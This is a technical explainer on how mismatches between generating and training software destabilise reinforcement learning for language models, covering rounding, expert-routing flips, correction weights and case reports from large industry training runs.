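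The generator and the trainer add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels, the small GPU programs for operations such as matrix multiplication. Even a single program can give different results for the same input, since many kernels divide up the work differently when the batch size changes. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model. The generator continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely next token was a colon followed by a line break. Differences this visible are rare. In a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest was nearly 1, or a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

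Small differences between the two programs' log-probabilities add up over a long answer. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports a difference of roughly 0.02 per token with an 8-bit generator. If the signs are random, the differences over 8,000 tokens add up to about $0.02 \times \sqrt{8{,}000} = 1.8$, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about 6.

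The gradient error can grow even faster. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, it is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length. This is because the gradient sums over all tokens, and the later a token comes, the more the text before it may differ from what the trainer's version of the policy would have written. Tripling the length therefore makes the worst-case bound nine times as large.

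### Expert-routing flips

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores the experts (sub-networks) in each layer and sends each token to the highest-scoring few. This selection can turn tiny rounding differences into large ones. If a layer uses eight experts and the eighth and ninth have scores of 0.1250 and 0.1249, an error of 0.0002 can swap them. The token then passes through different weights, which affects every later layer.

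Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, loaded the same weights into vLLM and a standard training library and compared the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens at 6,000 positions. They tested Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses four routed experts in each of its 24 layers, and an ordinary (dense) 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. In the mixture-of-experts model, the two programs chose different experts in an average of 3.7 layers per position. They chose the same experts in every layer at only 8 per cent of positions.

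| Difference in log-probability | Dense model | Mixture of experts, same experts in all layers | Mixture of experts, different experts in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.240 | 0.343 |
| Share above 0.5 | 0.003% | 4.51% | 10.35% |
| Share above 1 | 0.0001% | 0.47% | 1.62% |

Differences were larger for tokens where the two programs chose different experts, but even where they chose the same ones, the differences were three times as large as in the dense model. Routing differences at earlier tokens may explain this, because their effects carry forward through the keys and values that later tokens use. Yu and colleagues could not check this, because the programs had matched on all the earlier routing for only 0.25 per cent of tokens. They also did not force the programs to use the same experts, so the table can't establish how much of the mismatch the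 routing differences cause.

### What one bad token does to the update

Suppose the generator gives a token a probability of 0.4, while the trainer gives it 0.01. In 1,000 samples from the same context, the generator would produce the token about 400 times, while the trainer's version of the policy would produce it about 10 times.

The effect depends on where the old probability in PPO's ratio comes from. In many systems, the trainer recomputes it. If the generator gave a token probability 0.4 and the trainer gives it 0.01, the ratio then starts at $0.01/0.01 = 1$. This hides the mismatch, but the update counts the token 40 times as often as it should. Other systems use the probability that the generator stored, so the ratio starts at $0.01/0.4 = 0.025$ before any training on the batch.

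| Source of the old probability | Starting ratio | Update if the advantage is positive | Update if the advantage is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | 1 | full strength | full strength |
| Generator | 0.025 | 2.5 per cent of full strength | none, because the clip blocks it |

A weight of 0.025 is correct on average, since $400 \times 0.025 = 10$. But the clip treats the gap between the programs as a large drop in the token's probability caused by training. It therefore blocks the update when the advantage is negative, leaving only the updates that make this odd token more likely.

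The reverse case is harder to correct. If the generator assigns the token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer assigns it 0.4, the correct weight is 40. This correction is right on average, but most batches don't contain the token, and those that do get a very large gradient from it.

*LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes tokens like the one in the first example, found while training a model with GRPO to answer questions about images. In answers that went wrong, often only one or a few tokens had a severe mismatch. The probability of such a token could be above 0.4 in the generator and as low as 0.01 in the trainer, while the probabilities of other tokens in the answer differed by about 0.001. The text after a mismatched token was also unreliable, because the model had to continue from a token it would hardly ever have written.

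Training could then make the problem worse, because updates made unlikely tokens in the training data more likely, so later batches contained more garbled text. Entropy, gradient norm and the number of badly mismatched answers rose together, and reward eventually fell. This fits the proposed feedback loop, but because the metrics rose together, they don't show which one started the collapse.

### Removing the mismatch

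The zero-mismatch study tested the effect of mismatch directly by comparing two generators, vLLM and VeXact, under the same training method. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the trainer and always adds numbers in the same order, so it produces exactly the same probabilities as the trainer.

The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so neither reuse of old answers nor PPO's clip could affect the results. All rewards were verifiable. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved at first but got worse after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact, so the problem can arise without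 routing flips.

The study then trained the dense model with GRPO, using several updates per batch. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped almost to zero after about step 1,665. Using vLLM's stored probabilities avoided the final drop, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. VeXact was stable with all three random seeds, and it also did better in further runs with another dataset and a small Llama model.

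Stored probabilities don't solve the problem because the gradient still comes from the trainer. An update can improve the trainer's version of the policy without improving the version that generates the answers. In the first ten steps of a small test, 17.3 per cent of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage with vLLM, and none did with VeXact. The zero is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so one token's update can easily change another's probability. The training runs are therefore better evidence.

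When the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, the usual KL measure compares two probabilities from the same program. In this setup, the measure stayed close to its value in the VeXact run for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Developers need to compare the trainer's probabilities with the generator's to detect the mismatch.

### Correction weights

The most common remedy multiplies each token's update by the ratio

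$$k = \frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}}{\pi_{\text{generator}}},$$

with both probabilities calculated from the weights that generated the answer. Truncation caps $k$, often at 2, so that rare tokens can't dominate a batch. Masking ignores a token altogether if its $k$ lies outside a chosen range.

Yu and colleagues point out that $k$ depends on how confident the model is as well as on how much the programs disagree. If $p$ is the trainer's probability and $o$ is the trainer's odds for the token divided by the generator's, then

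$$k - 1 = (1-p)(o-1).$$

If the trainer's odds are twice the generator's, the ratio of their probabilities, $k$, is 1.9 for a token with a trainer probability of $p = 0.1$ but only 1.01 for one with $p = 0.99$. Capping $k$ at 2 lets the odds for the second token differ by a factor of up to 101. Calibrated importance sampling (CIS) instead caps the odds ratio, $o$, at 3.3 for tokens with $p$ up to 0.995. Above that it allows larger differences, because a tight cap would mostly act on rounding errors in the stored probabilities.

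They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy over three seeds.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncation at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masking (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
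| 16-bit format with finer rounding | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS came first on all three models, but its lead over masking was only 0.4 to 0.9 points, close to the variation between seeds. The uncorrected models also ended slightly better than they started, so the table compares how well the models learned but is only weak evidence about whether the corrections prevent collapse.

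In one ablation, raising all small weights to at least about a half reduced the Qwen1.5 average from 34.8 to 6.0, which shows how much damage tokens like the one in the first example can do. That token, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01, would then have a weight of 0.505, about 20 times too high.

Studies disagree on whether correcting for the mismatch prevents collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that truncating token weights prevented it in a 4-billion-parameter model, while masking made the collapse more complete than with no correction. In *LongCat-Next*, truncation and masking delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps. In the zero-mismatch study, GRPO stayed close to the VeXact run when the researchers truncated token weights and also discarded answers with a large total mismatch. They could judge their settings against VeXact, a reference most developers don't have.

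Token weights can fail, probably because they reduce the influence of the bad token but not of the text that follows it, whose own ratios may be close to 1. Averaging over an answer, as Qwen's sequence-level method does, can hide the bad token. In an answer of 1,000 tokens with one ratio of 0.025 and the rest at 1, the geometric mean is 0.996. The LongCat team therefore discards the whole answer if any token's two probabilities differ by more than a set amount. It also discards answers with unusually high entropy, but doesn't report how much each filter helps.

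PPO's clipping does not replace these corrections. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle, with an 8-bit generator and a 16-bit trainer. PPO reached 26.2 per cent accuracy and a plain policy gradient reached 26.4, compared with 46.5 for ordinary on-policy training. Truncated weights raised accuracy with the 8-bit generator to 43.2 per cent.

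Another correction, score centering, recovered the full 46.5 per cent. In on-policy training, giving every possible next token the same advantage has no effect on average, because the resulting updates cancel out. With a mismatch they no longer cancel, and score centering subtracts the remainder. It reached only 12.2 per cent when the generator's weights were stale, so a fix for rounding may not work for staleness.

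### Making the two programs agree

Developers can also reduce the mismatch itself, but exact agreement slows the system down. *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the average slowdown at a factor of two, which would cancel much of the benefit of a fast generator.

Generating with low-precision numbers saves time but widens the gap between the generator's and trainer's probabilities if the trainer still uses 16 bits. In QaRL, the trainer calculates probabilities with the same low-precision arithmetic as the generator, but keeps 16-bit weights and calculates gradients at higher precision. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model averaged 51.2 per cent on mathematics with this method, 45.7 with low-precision generation alone and 52.1 with 16 bits throughout. Training was 1.3 times as fast as with 16 bits. QaRL also includes a new loss that drops whole answers with extreme probability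 ratios, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

Closer agreement may also make the generator's stored probabilities more useful. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that, after its developers systematically aligned the two programs, using these probabilities in PPO's clip saved time and gave higher rewards late in training than recomputing them.

Another option is to replace bfloat16 with FP16, which also uses 16 bits but has gaps between adjacent values one-eighth as large. FP16 has a much narrower range, so very small gradients can become zero. Two earlier studies cited in the zero-mismatch paper found that FP16 made training more stable. In later work, however, FP16 improved the averages of Yu and colleagues' three models by less than 0.3 points, and Zhang and colleagues saw training collapse much as it did with bfloat16. Gu and colleagues got invalid gradients when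 they stored the trainer's weights in FP16.

For mixture-of-experts models, the generator can record which experts it chose for each token, and the trainer can send the token to the same ones. The router can still learn, because the trainer recalculates how much weight each chosen expert gets. Yang and colleagues did this for their 122-billion-parameter model, which uses 8 of 256 experts in each of 48 layers. At 4 bytes per choice, the record takes $48 \times 8 \times 4 = 1{,}536$ bytes per token, or about 48 MiB for an answer of 33,000 tokens. Keeping this record slowed generation by less than 3 per cent.

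Yang and colleagues also had to keep the exact tokens the generator produced. Their model works through many steps in a command line, and the surrounding software turns each message into text and back into tokens. The same text can split into different tokens the second time, so the trainer would calculate probabilities for tokens the generator never produced. With exact tokens and replayed routing, the average difference in log-probability between generator and trainer fell from 0.021 to 0.013. Some difference should remain because the answers came from the model as it was one update earlier. They did not test the two changes separately or show that training collapsed without them.

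Their run used PPO with a full-size critic and still had the mismatch, because the mismatch is in the policy's token probabilities, which the critic doesn't calculate. The controlled experiments on collapse, however, used methods without a critic and had verifiable rewards. RLHF with the same software also has the mismatch, since it arises before the reward model scores the answer, but chat answers are shorter, so the mismatch accumulates over fewer tokens.

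### Rounding or optimisation?

Zhang and colleagues dispute that numerical precision is the main cause of the mismatch. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, making one update per batch so that staleness was not a factor. In the 4-billion-parameter run, the mismatch rose sharply and accuracy collapsed at about the same time, around step 300. The gradient norm had also been rising. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small with the same software and number format. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions where small rounding errors have larger effects.

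Zhang and colleagues recommend lowering the learning rate before the collapse. They time the first cut by average answer length, which suddenly rose in both models from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, at step 110 in the smaller model and step 90 in the larger. They recommend halving the learning rate at about 1.8 times the step where this rise occurs, and again each time the same number of steps passes, down to a tenth of its original value. This stabilised both models, and it also worked for the smaller one with FP16 or masked weights. Waiting until step 250 only delayed the smaller model's collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models in one family, so it may not apply to others.

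However, a successful remedy doesn't establish the cause, because smaller updates will also slow the damage if rounding errors bias every update. Song and colleagues' runs were also stable at low enough learning rates, although the problem there was stale data. Part of the measured rise could also come from longer answers, because the paper's mismatch measure sums differences over all tokens. But answers had grown long almost 200 steps before the collapse, so length can't explain everything.

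The zero-mismatch study is stronger evidence on the cause because it changed only the generator. Training no longer collapsed, so rounding was necessary for the collapse in those runs. Optimisation may still make the mismatch grow. The most plausible account is that rounding creates a small error, which training can amplify until it does serious damage.

Li and colleagues measured rounding and policy movement separately. They had the trainer calculate each token's probability a second time with the generator's weights, which splits the total difference into two parts:

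$$\underbrace{\log \pi_{\text{trainer}}^{\text{new}} - \log \pi_{\text{trainer}}^{\text{old}}}_{\text{change in weights}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log \pi_{\text{trainer}}^{\text{old}} - \log \pi_{\text{generator}}^{\text{old}}}_{\text{difference between programs}}.$$

In Li and colleagues' 40-step runs with the 8-bit generator, the difference between the generating and training programs stayed near 0.02 per token throughout. With a stale 16-bit generator, the part of the mismatch due to changed weights grew about a hundredfold. These results appear to contradict Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Precision*, in which the mismatch grew without any staleness, but the trouble there began long after step 40.

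Repeating Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter run with an exactly matching generator and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ would help to settle the dispute. If training still collapsed around step 300, optimisation alone would be enough to cause the collapse. If training stayed stable, rounding would be necessary there too, and the lower learning rate would only keep its effects small. Researchers could also save the weights at several points in a collapsing run and have both programs score the same fixed set of answers with each saved version. If the difference per token grew, the weights would have become more sensitive to rounding. If it grew only on newly generated answers, the cause would be the longer or stranger text that the policy had started to write.

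## What developers report from large training runs

Most controlled experiments on collapse use models with at most about 30 billion parameters. At 18 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes 18 TB of memory, or at least 225 GPUs with 80 GB each, before it processes any text. Hardly anyone outside large companies can do that, so almost all the evidence of what goes wrong at that size comes from the companies' own accounts.

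These accounts are case reports. A company usually makes many changes in a single full-size run and doesn't repeat the run without them, so it is hard to tell which change helped. It also has little reason to publish its failed runs and an incentive to make the successful one look well planned. An admission that something broke is therefore more credible than a claim about which remedy fixed it.

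### A flipped sign at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues describe an accident from 2019, when they were training the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. This makes sense if the two flips overlapped. Reversing the whole reward, $R - \beta\,\text{KL}$, gives $-R + \beta\,\text{KL}$, which rewards the policy for drifting away from normal language. Flipping the penalty a second time gives $-R - \beta\,\text{KL}$, which rewards it for writing the worst text it can in fluent English.

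In one run reported by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. PPO had correctly optimized the wrong reward, and metrics such as KL divergence and entropy might well have looked normal. Reading a few answers would have revealed the problem. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller halt a run, much as Toyota workers can stop a production line by pulling the Andon cord.

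Their summarisation runs collected labels, retrained the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, so a bug in any part broke the whole process. They often noticed drops in labelling quality only after a run had ended. They recommended collecting labels in large batches and freezing the reward model while PPO runs, and OpenAI did this in its next project.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a failed attempt to save computation by using one network as both policy and reward model. The reward model had at most 60,000 labelled examples, while the policy trained on 2 million answers. Keeping the network good at both tasks required many passes over the labels, which led to overfitting.

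### What OpenAI's larger runs cost

Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model. The run generated a million summaries of at most 48 tokens, and each took about 28 GPU-seconds. The team kept the models' weights in 32 bits because this improved the results of reinforcement learning. They chose PPO's learning rates by experimenting only a little and extrapolating roughly from model size. The overall expense, including thousands of hours of labelling, also prevented them from training an important control, a supervised model that learned from an equally expensive set of human-written summaries.

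For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model and critic at 6 billion parameters to save compute and keep training stable, although a 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict preferences slightly better. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained well across a wide range of learning rates and led to equally good policies.

The computation for the largest model is reported in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

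| Training | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| Pre-training GPT-3 | 3,640 |
| SFT | 4.9 |
| PPO with pre-training text mixed in | 60 |

PPO took 1.6 per cent as much computation as pre-training but twelve times as much as SFT. Most of the difference from SFT probably comes from the pre-training text, which the developers added because PPO alone had made the model worse at tasks such as reading comprehension and translation. They used eight pre-training texts for every answer, or about 2 million in total. If each filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, this was 4.2 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the pre-training text alone accounts for

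$$\frac{6 \times 175 \times 10^9 \times 4.2 \times 10^9}{8.64 \times 10^{19}} \approx 51 \text{ petaflop/s-days.}$$

That leaves about 9 for PPO itself, around twice as much as SFT. Yet the same mixture only doubled training time compared with PPO alone, which fits the evidence that generation is slow despite needing little arithmetic.

For the policies with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, every PPO run without pre-training text diverged at learning rates above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$. Runs with the extra text were less sensitive to the learning rate. At 175 billion parameters, the cost of training limited the developers to two learning rates. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with a KL coefficient of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Even a coefficient of 2 didn't restore the lost performance on reading comprehension, so a strong KL penalty couldn't replace the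 pre-training text.

### GSPO and collapse that resists restarting

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some runs collapsed when the Qwen team at Alibaba trained large models with GRPO. Going back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) did not help, nor did retuning the clip range, allowing longer answers or changing the prompts. The team doesn't say how many runs collapsed or how early a checkpoint it went back to.

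It blames the probability ratio at each token. The ratio is meant to correct for text that a slightly older policy wrote, but such a correction is accurate only on average over many samples, and GRPO has just one sample at each position. The noise adds up over long answers. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) therefore uses one ratio for the whole answer. For answer $y_i$ with $T_i$ tokens, it is

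$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i},$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The objective applies PPO's clip to this number:

$$L^{\text{GSPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(s_i\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right].$$

The advantages $\hat{A}_i$ are the same as in GRPO. High and low token ratios largely cancel, so the clipping limits have to be very narrow. The Qwen team set $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.0003 and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO.

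Suppose a correct four-token answer has token ratios of 1.3, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. GRPO blocks only the first token. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1.007. This is above its upper limit of 1.0004, so GSPO excludes the whole answer from the update. In the team's runs, GSPO blocked about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned faster.

The test used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters and split each batch into four updates. GSPO trained steadily and scored higher than GRPO for the same amount of computation. This comparison is fairer than most in company reports, because the team tuned GRPO's clip range and gave it Routing Replay, a technique it needed to train properly. After each update, about 10 per cent of the experts the model chose for the same answer changed, which made the token ratios jump. Routing Replay stores the old policy's choice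 of experts and makes the new policy use the same ones when the ratios are calculated. GSPO saved memory and communication because it worked without Routing Replay. The team later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

The explanation for GSPO's result is less convincing than the result itself. GSPO also has only one sample of each answer, and its ratio is not the exact correction either, because it takes a root of the probability ratio for the whole answer. Its limits allow the probability of a 1,000-token answer to fall by 26 per cent or rise by 49 per cent, and that of a 10,000-token answer to fall to a twentieth of its original value or rise 55-fold.

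The ratio may also matter mostly for deciding which answers to leave out. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clip in both versions, on a model of the same type and size. It offers preliminary evidence that the benefit comes from the clip. This is plausible because an answer within the clip's limits has a weight between 0.9997 and 1.0004, which is almost the same as a weight of 1.

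The Qwen team also expects GSPO to tolerate small differences between the generating and training software, so that developers could use the generator's stored probabilities directly. Averaging reduces the effect of rounding errors, but it can hide a single badly mismatched token, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-token answer with a geometric mean of 0.996. GSPO would block this answer if its advantage were negative, but would train on every token at almost full strength if its advantage were positive.

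### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. The developers trained separate versions for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them through SFT and a final round of reinforcement learning. They used a modified GRPO throughout. The project used both verifiable and learned rewards, which came from running code, a language model acting as judge, or a trained reward model. The collapses they describe in most detail happened in the science and mathematics run.

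Small numerical differences between the generating and training software sometimes built up until the run diverged. Like the Qwen team, Microsoft AI found that restarting from a checkpoint before the collapse often failed. It attributes this to damage that was already in the weights many steps before performance fell.

The developers' solution was self-distillation. They took about a million answers that the policy had written during reinforcement learning, used them for SFT on a model from before that training, and then resumed reinforcement learning. The new weights had never been through the faulty updates. Answers from several strong checkpoints worked better than answers from the last one alone, perhaps because they were more varied. Restricting the data to correct answers made little difference. The team also used this procedure to carry its progress over to newer base models, so not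 every restart was a response to a collapse.

Two changes to GRPO were meant to prevent instability. The first limits extreme probability ratios that PPO's clip lets through. Suppose a token in a wrong answer had a probability of 0.0001 under the old policy and now has 0.02. The ratio of new to old is 200, and PPO does not clip it because the advantage is negative. The token's contribution to the gradient is then 200 times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1. Microsoft AI found that such tokens sometimes caused enormous gradients, so it ignores any token with a ratio above 50. It saw fewer gradient spikes after making this change.

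The other change adjusts the upper clip limit during training. The software raises the limit when the policy's entropy falls below a target of 0.3, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, and lowers it when entropy is above the target. The clip lets a token's probability ratio fall to 0.4 or rise to between 2.5 and 5, a much wider range than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2. An entropy bonus in the loss worked less well. In ablations by Zheng, Dou and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model, a 10 per cent change to the limit on such a bonus had been enough to cause a collapse.

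Sampling caused another failure. The generator chose only from the most likely tokens that together had 97 per cent of the probability. When the trainer calculated probabilities over the full vocabulary, training could diverge within a few steps. The developers fixed this by recording the tokens the generator excluded and excluding them in the trainer too. As answers grew longer, the model also started to mix foreign words into its English reasoning, and these words tended to appear when the mismatch between the generator and trainer spiked. A small penalty for each non-English word reduced the problem. The LongCat team saw a similar link between odd tokens and mismatch, but in neither case is it clear which caused the other.

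Microsoft AI trained asynchronously, refreshing the policy that generated answers every five updates. The software discarded answers from policies more than eight refreshes, or 40 updates, old. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$, so the refresh interval times the learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, above the level at which all of Song and colleagues' plain GRPO runs had collapsed. Something in Microsoft AI's recipe evidently prevented a collapse, and it may have been the clipping, the much larger batches or the model itself. The developers still lowered the learning rate to $9 \times 10^{-7}$ for very long answers, which tend to be the most out of date.

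The developers saved computation by starting with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer and raising it in stages to 128,000. For each problem, the policy first generated 16 answers. It generated the rest of the group of 128 only if between 5 and 80 per cent of the first 16 were successful, to avoid generating a full group for problems that were too easy or too hard.

Collapses became rarer as the developers improved the algorithm and the software. Because they made many improvements during the same run, the separate effects are unknown. The developers also don't report how many collapses occurred or how much computation they lost as a result.

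### Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model of about the same size, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Cursor, which makes a code editor, started from the model Kimi K2.5, continued its pre-training on code, and then trained it on software tasks with asynchronous reinforcement learning. The algorithm is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by answer length or by the group's standard deviation. It has no critic, and the policy never trains on the same prompt twice.

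The most specific failures came from number formats. Cursor used 4-bit numbers in the model's expert layers to make generation fast. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software stores shared scale factors that stretch those values over the range the model needs. In the standard format, one factor covers a whole table of numbers from many tokens. How one token is rounded therefore depends on the other text in the batch, and an earlier token can pick up information from a later one. Reinforcement learning diverged with this format. Giving each token its own factor was slower but solved the problem.

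GPUs can divide numbers exactly or use a faster approximation. Cursor reports that using the approximation when converting to 4-bit numbers made training diverge after roughly a hundred steps. The same approximation never caused divergence in the backward pass, which used 8-bit numbers. Cursor doesn't explain the difference, but its account is unusually informative for a company report because it ties a failure to a single operation that few outsiders would have thought to test.

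Cursor also reduced mismatch by recording which experts the generator used and reusing them in the trainer, except where a recorded expert was implausible according to the trainer's calculations. It sent new weights to the generator after every training step, and the generator could load them in the middle of an answer. The updates were small, so Cursor sent only the changes, a few gigabytes for the whole model.

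Cursor also changed how it estimates the KL penalty. GRPO usually uses $r - 1 - \log r$, where $r$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. This estimate varies little when the models are similar but a lot when they aren't. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, $r$ is 500 and the estimate is 493. Cursor used $-\log r$, which gives −6.2 for the same token and has the same average over many samples. The company supports this choice with a calculation on simple bell curves and doesn't report a training run that failed with the other formula.

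The developers also watched the model's behaviour and occasionally added new rewards to correct bad habits. At one stage the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the command line. On Cursor's own benchmark, the final model scored 61.3 per cent and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, but the gain includes the effect of the extra pre-training. The report doesn't mention the final run collapsing.

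### What the runs have in common

Critics shrank and then disappeared, and developers reused each answer less.

| Run | Policy size | Critic | Passes over each batch | Updates before the generating policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million | shares the policy's network | 4 | 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 4 | at least 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 175 billion | 6 billion | 1 | 8 |
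| Qwen team | 30 billion | none | 1 | 4 |
| Microsoft AI | 1 trillion | none | – | 5 |
| Cursor | 1.04 trillion | none | 1 | 1 |

The number of updates per batch did not fall steadily. InstructGPT made only one pass over each batch, but it split the batch into eight parts and so made more updates than the 2019 work did in four passes. The trend away from critics also has exceptions, such as ByteDance's VAPO and the 122-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues trained with a full-size critic.

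Large runs also need protection from ordinary machine failures. Cursor kept spare machines ready and saved partly finished programming sessions as well as model weights, and its training continued through outages of the generating software. Such measures don't help when the saved weights are already damaged, which is why Microsoft AI had to go back to a model from before reinforcement learning.

The three recent recipes agree more about the software than about the algorithm. The Qwen team, Microsoft AI and Cursor all had trouble with probabilities that changed for reasons other than learning, and Z.ai took similar care to keep exact tokens and probabilities for GLM-5. But Microsoft AI divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, while Cursor avoids this because it can turn tiny differences into large updates. Both choices can be sensible, because Microsoft AI trains only on groups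 in which 10 to 80 per cent of answers succeed. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is then at least 0.3, so the division magnifies a difference by at most about 3.3 times. A developer who copied the division without the filter would get the problem Cursor describes.
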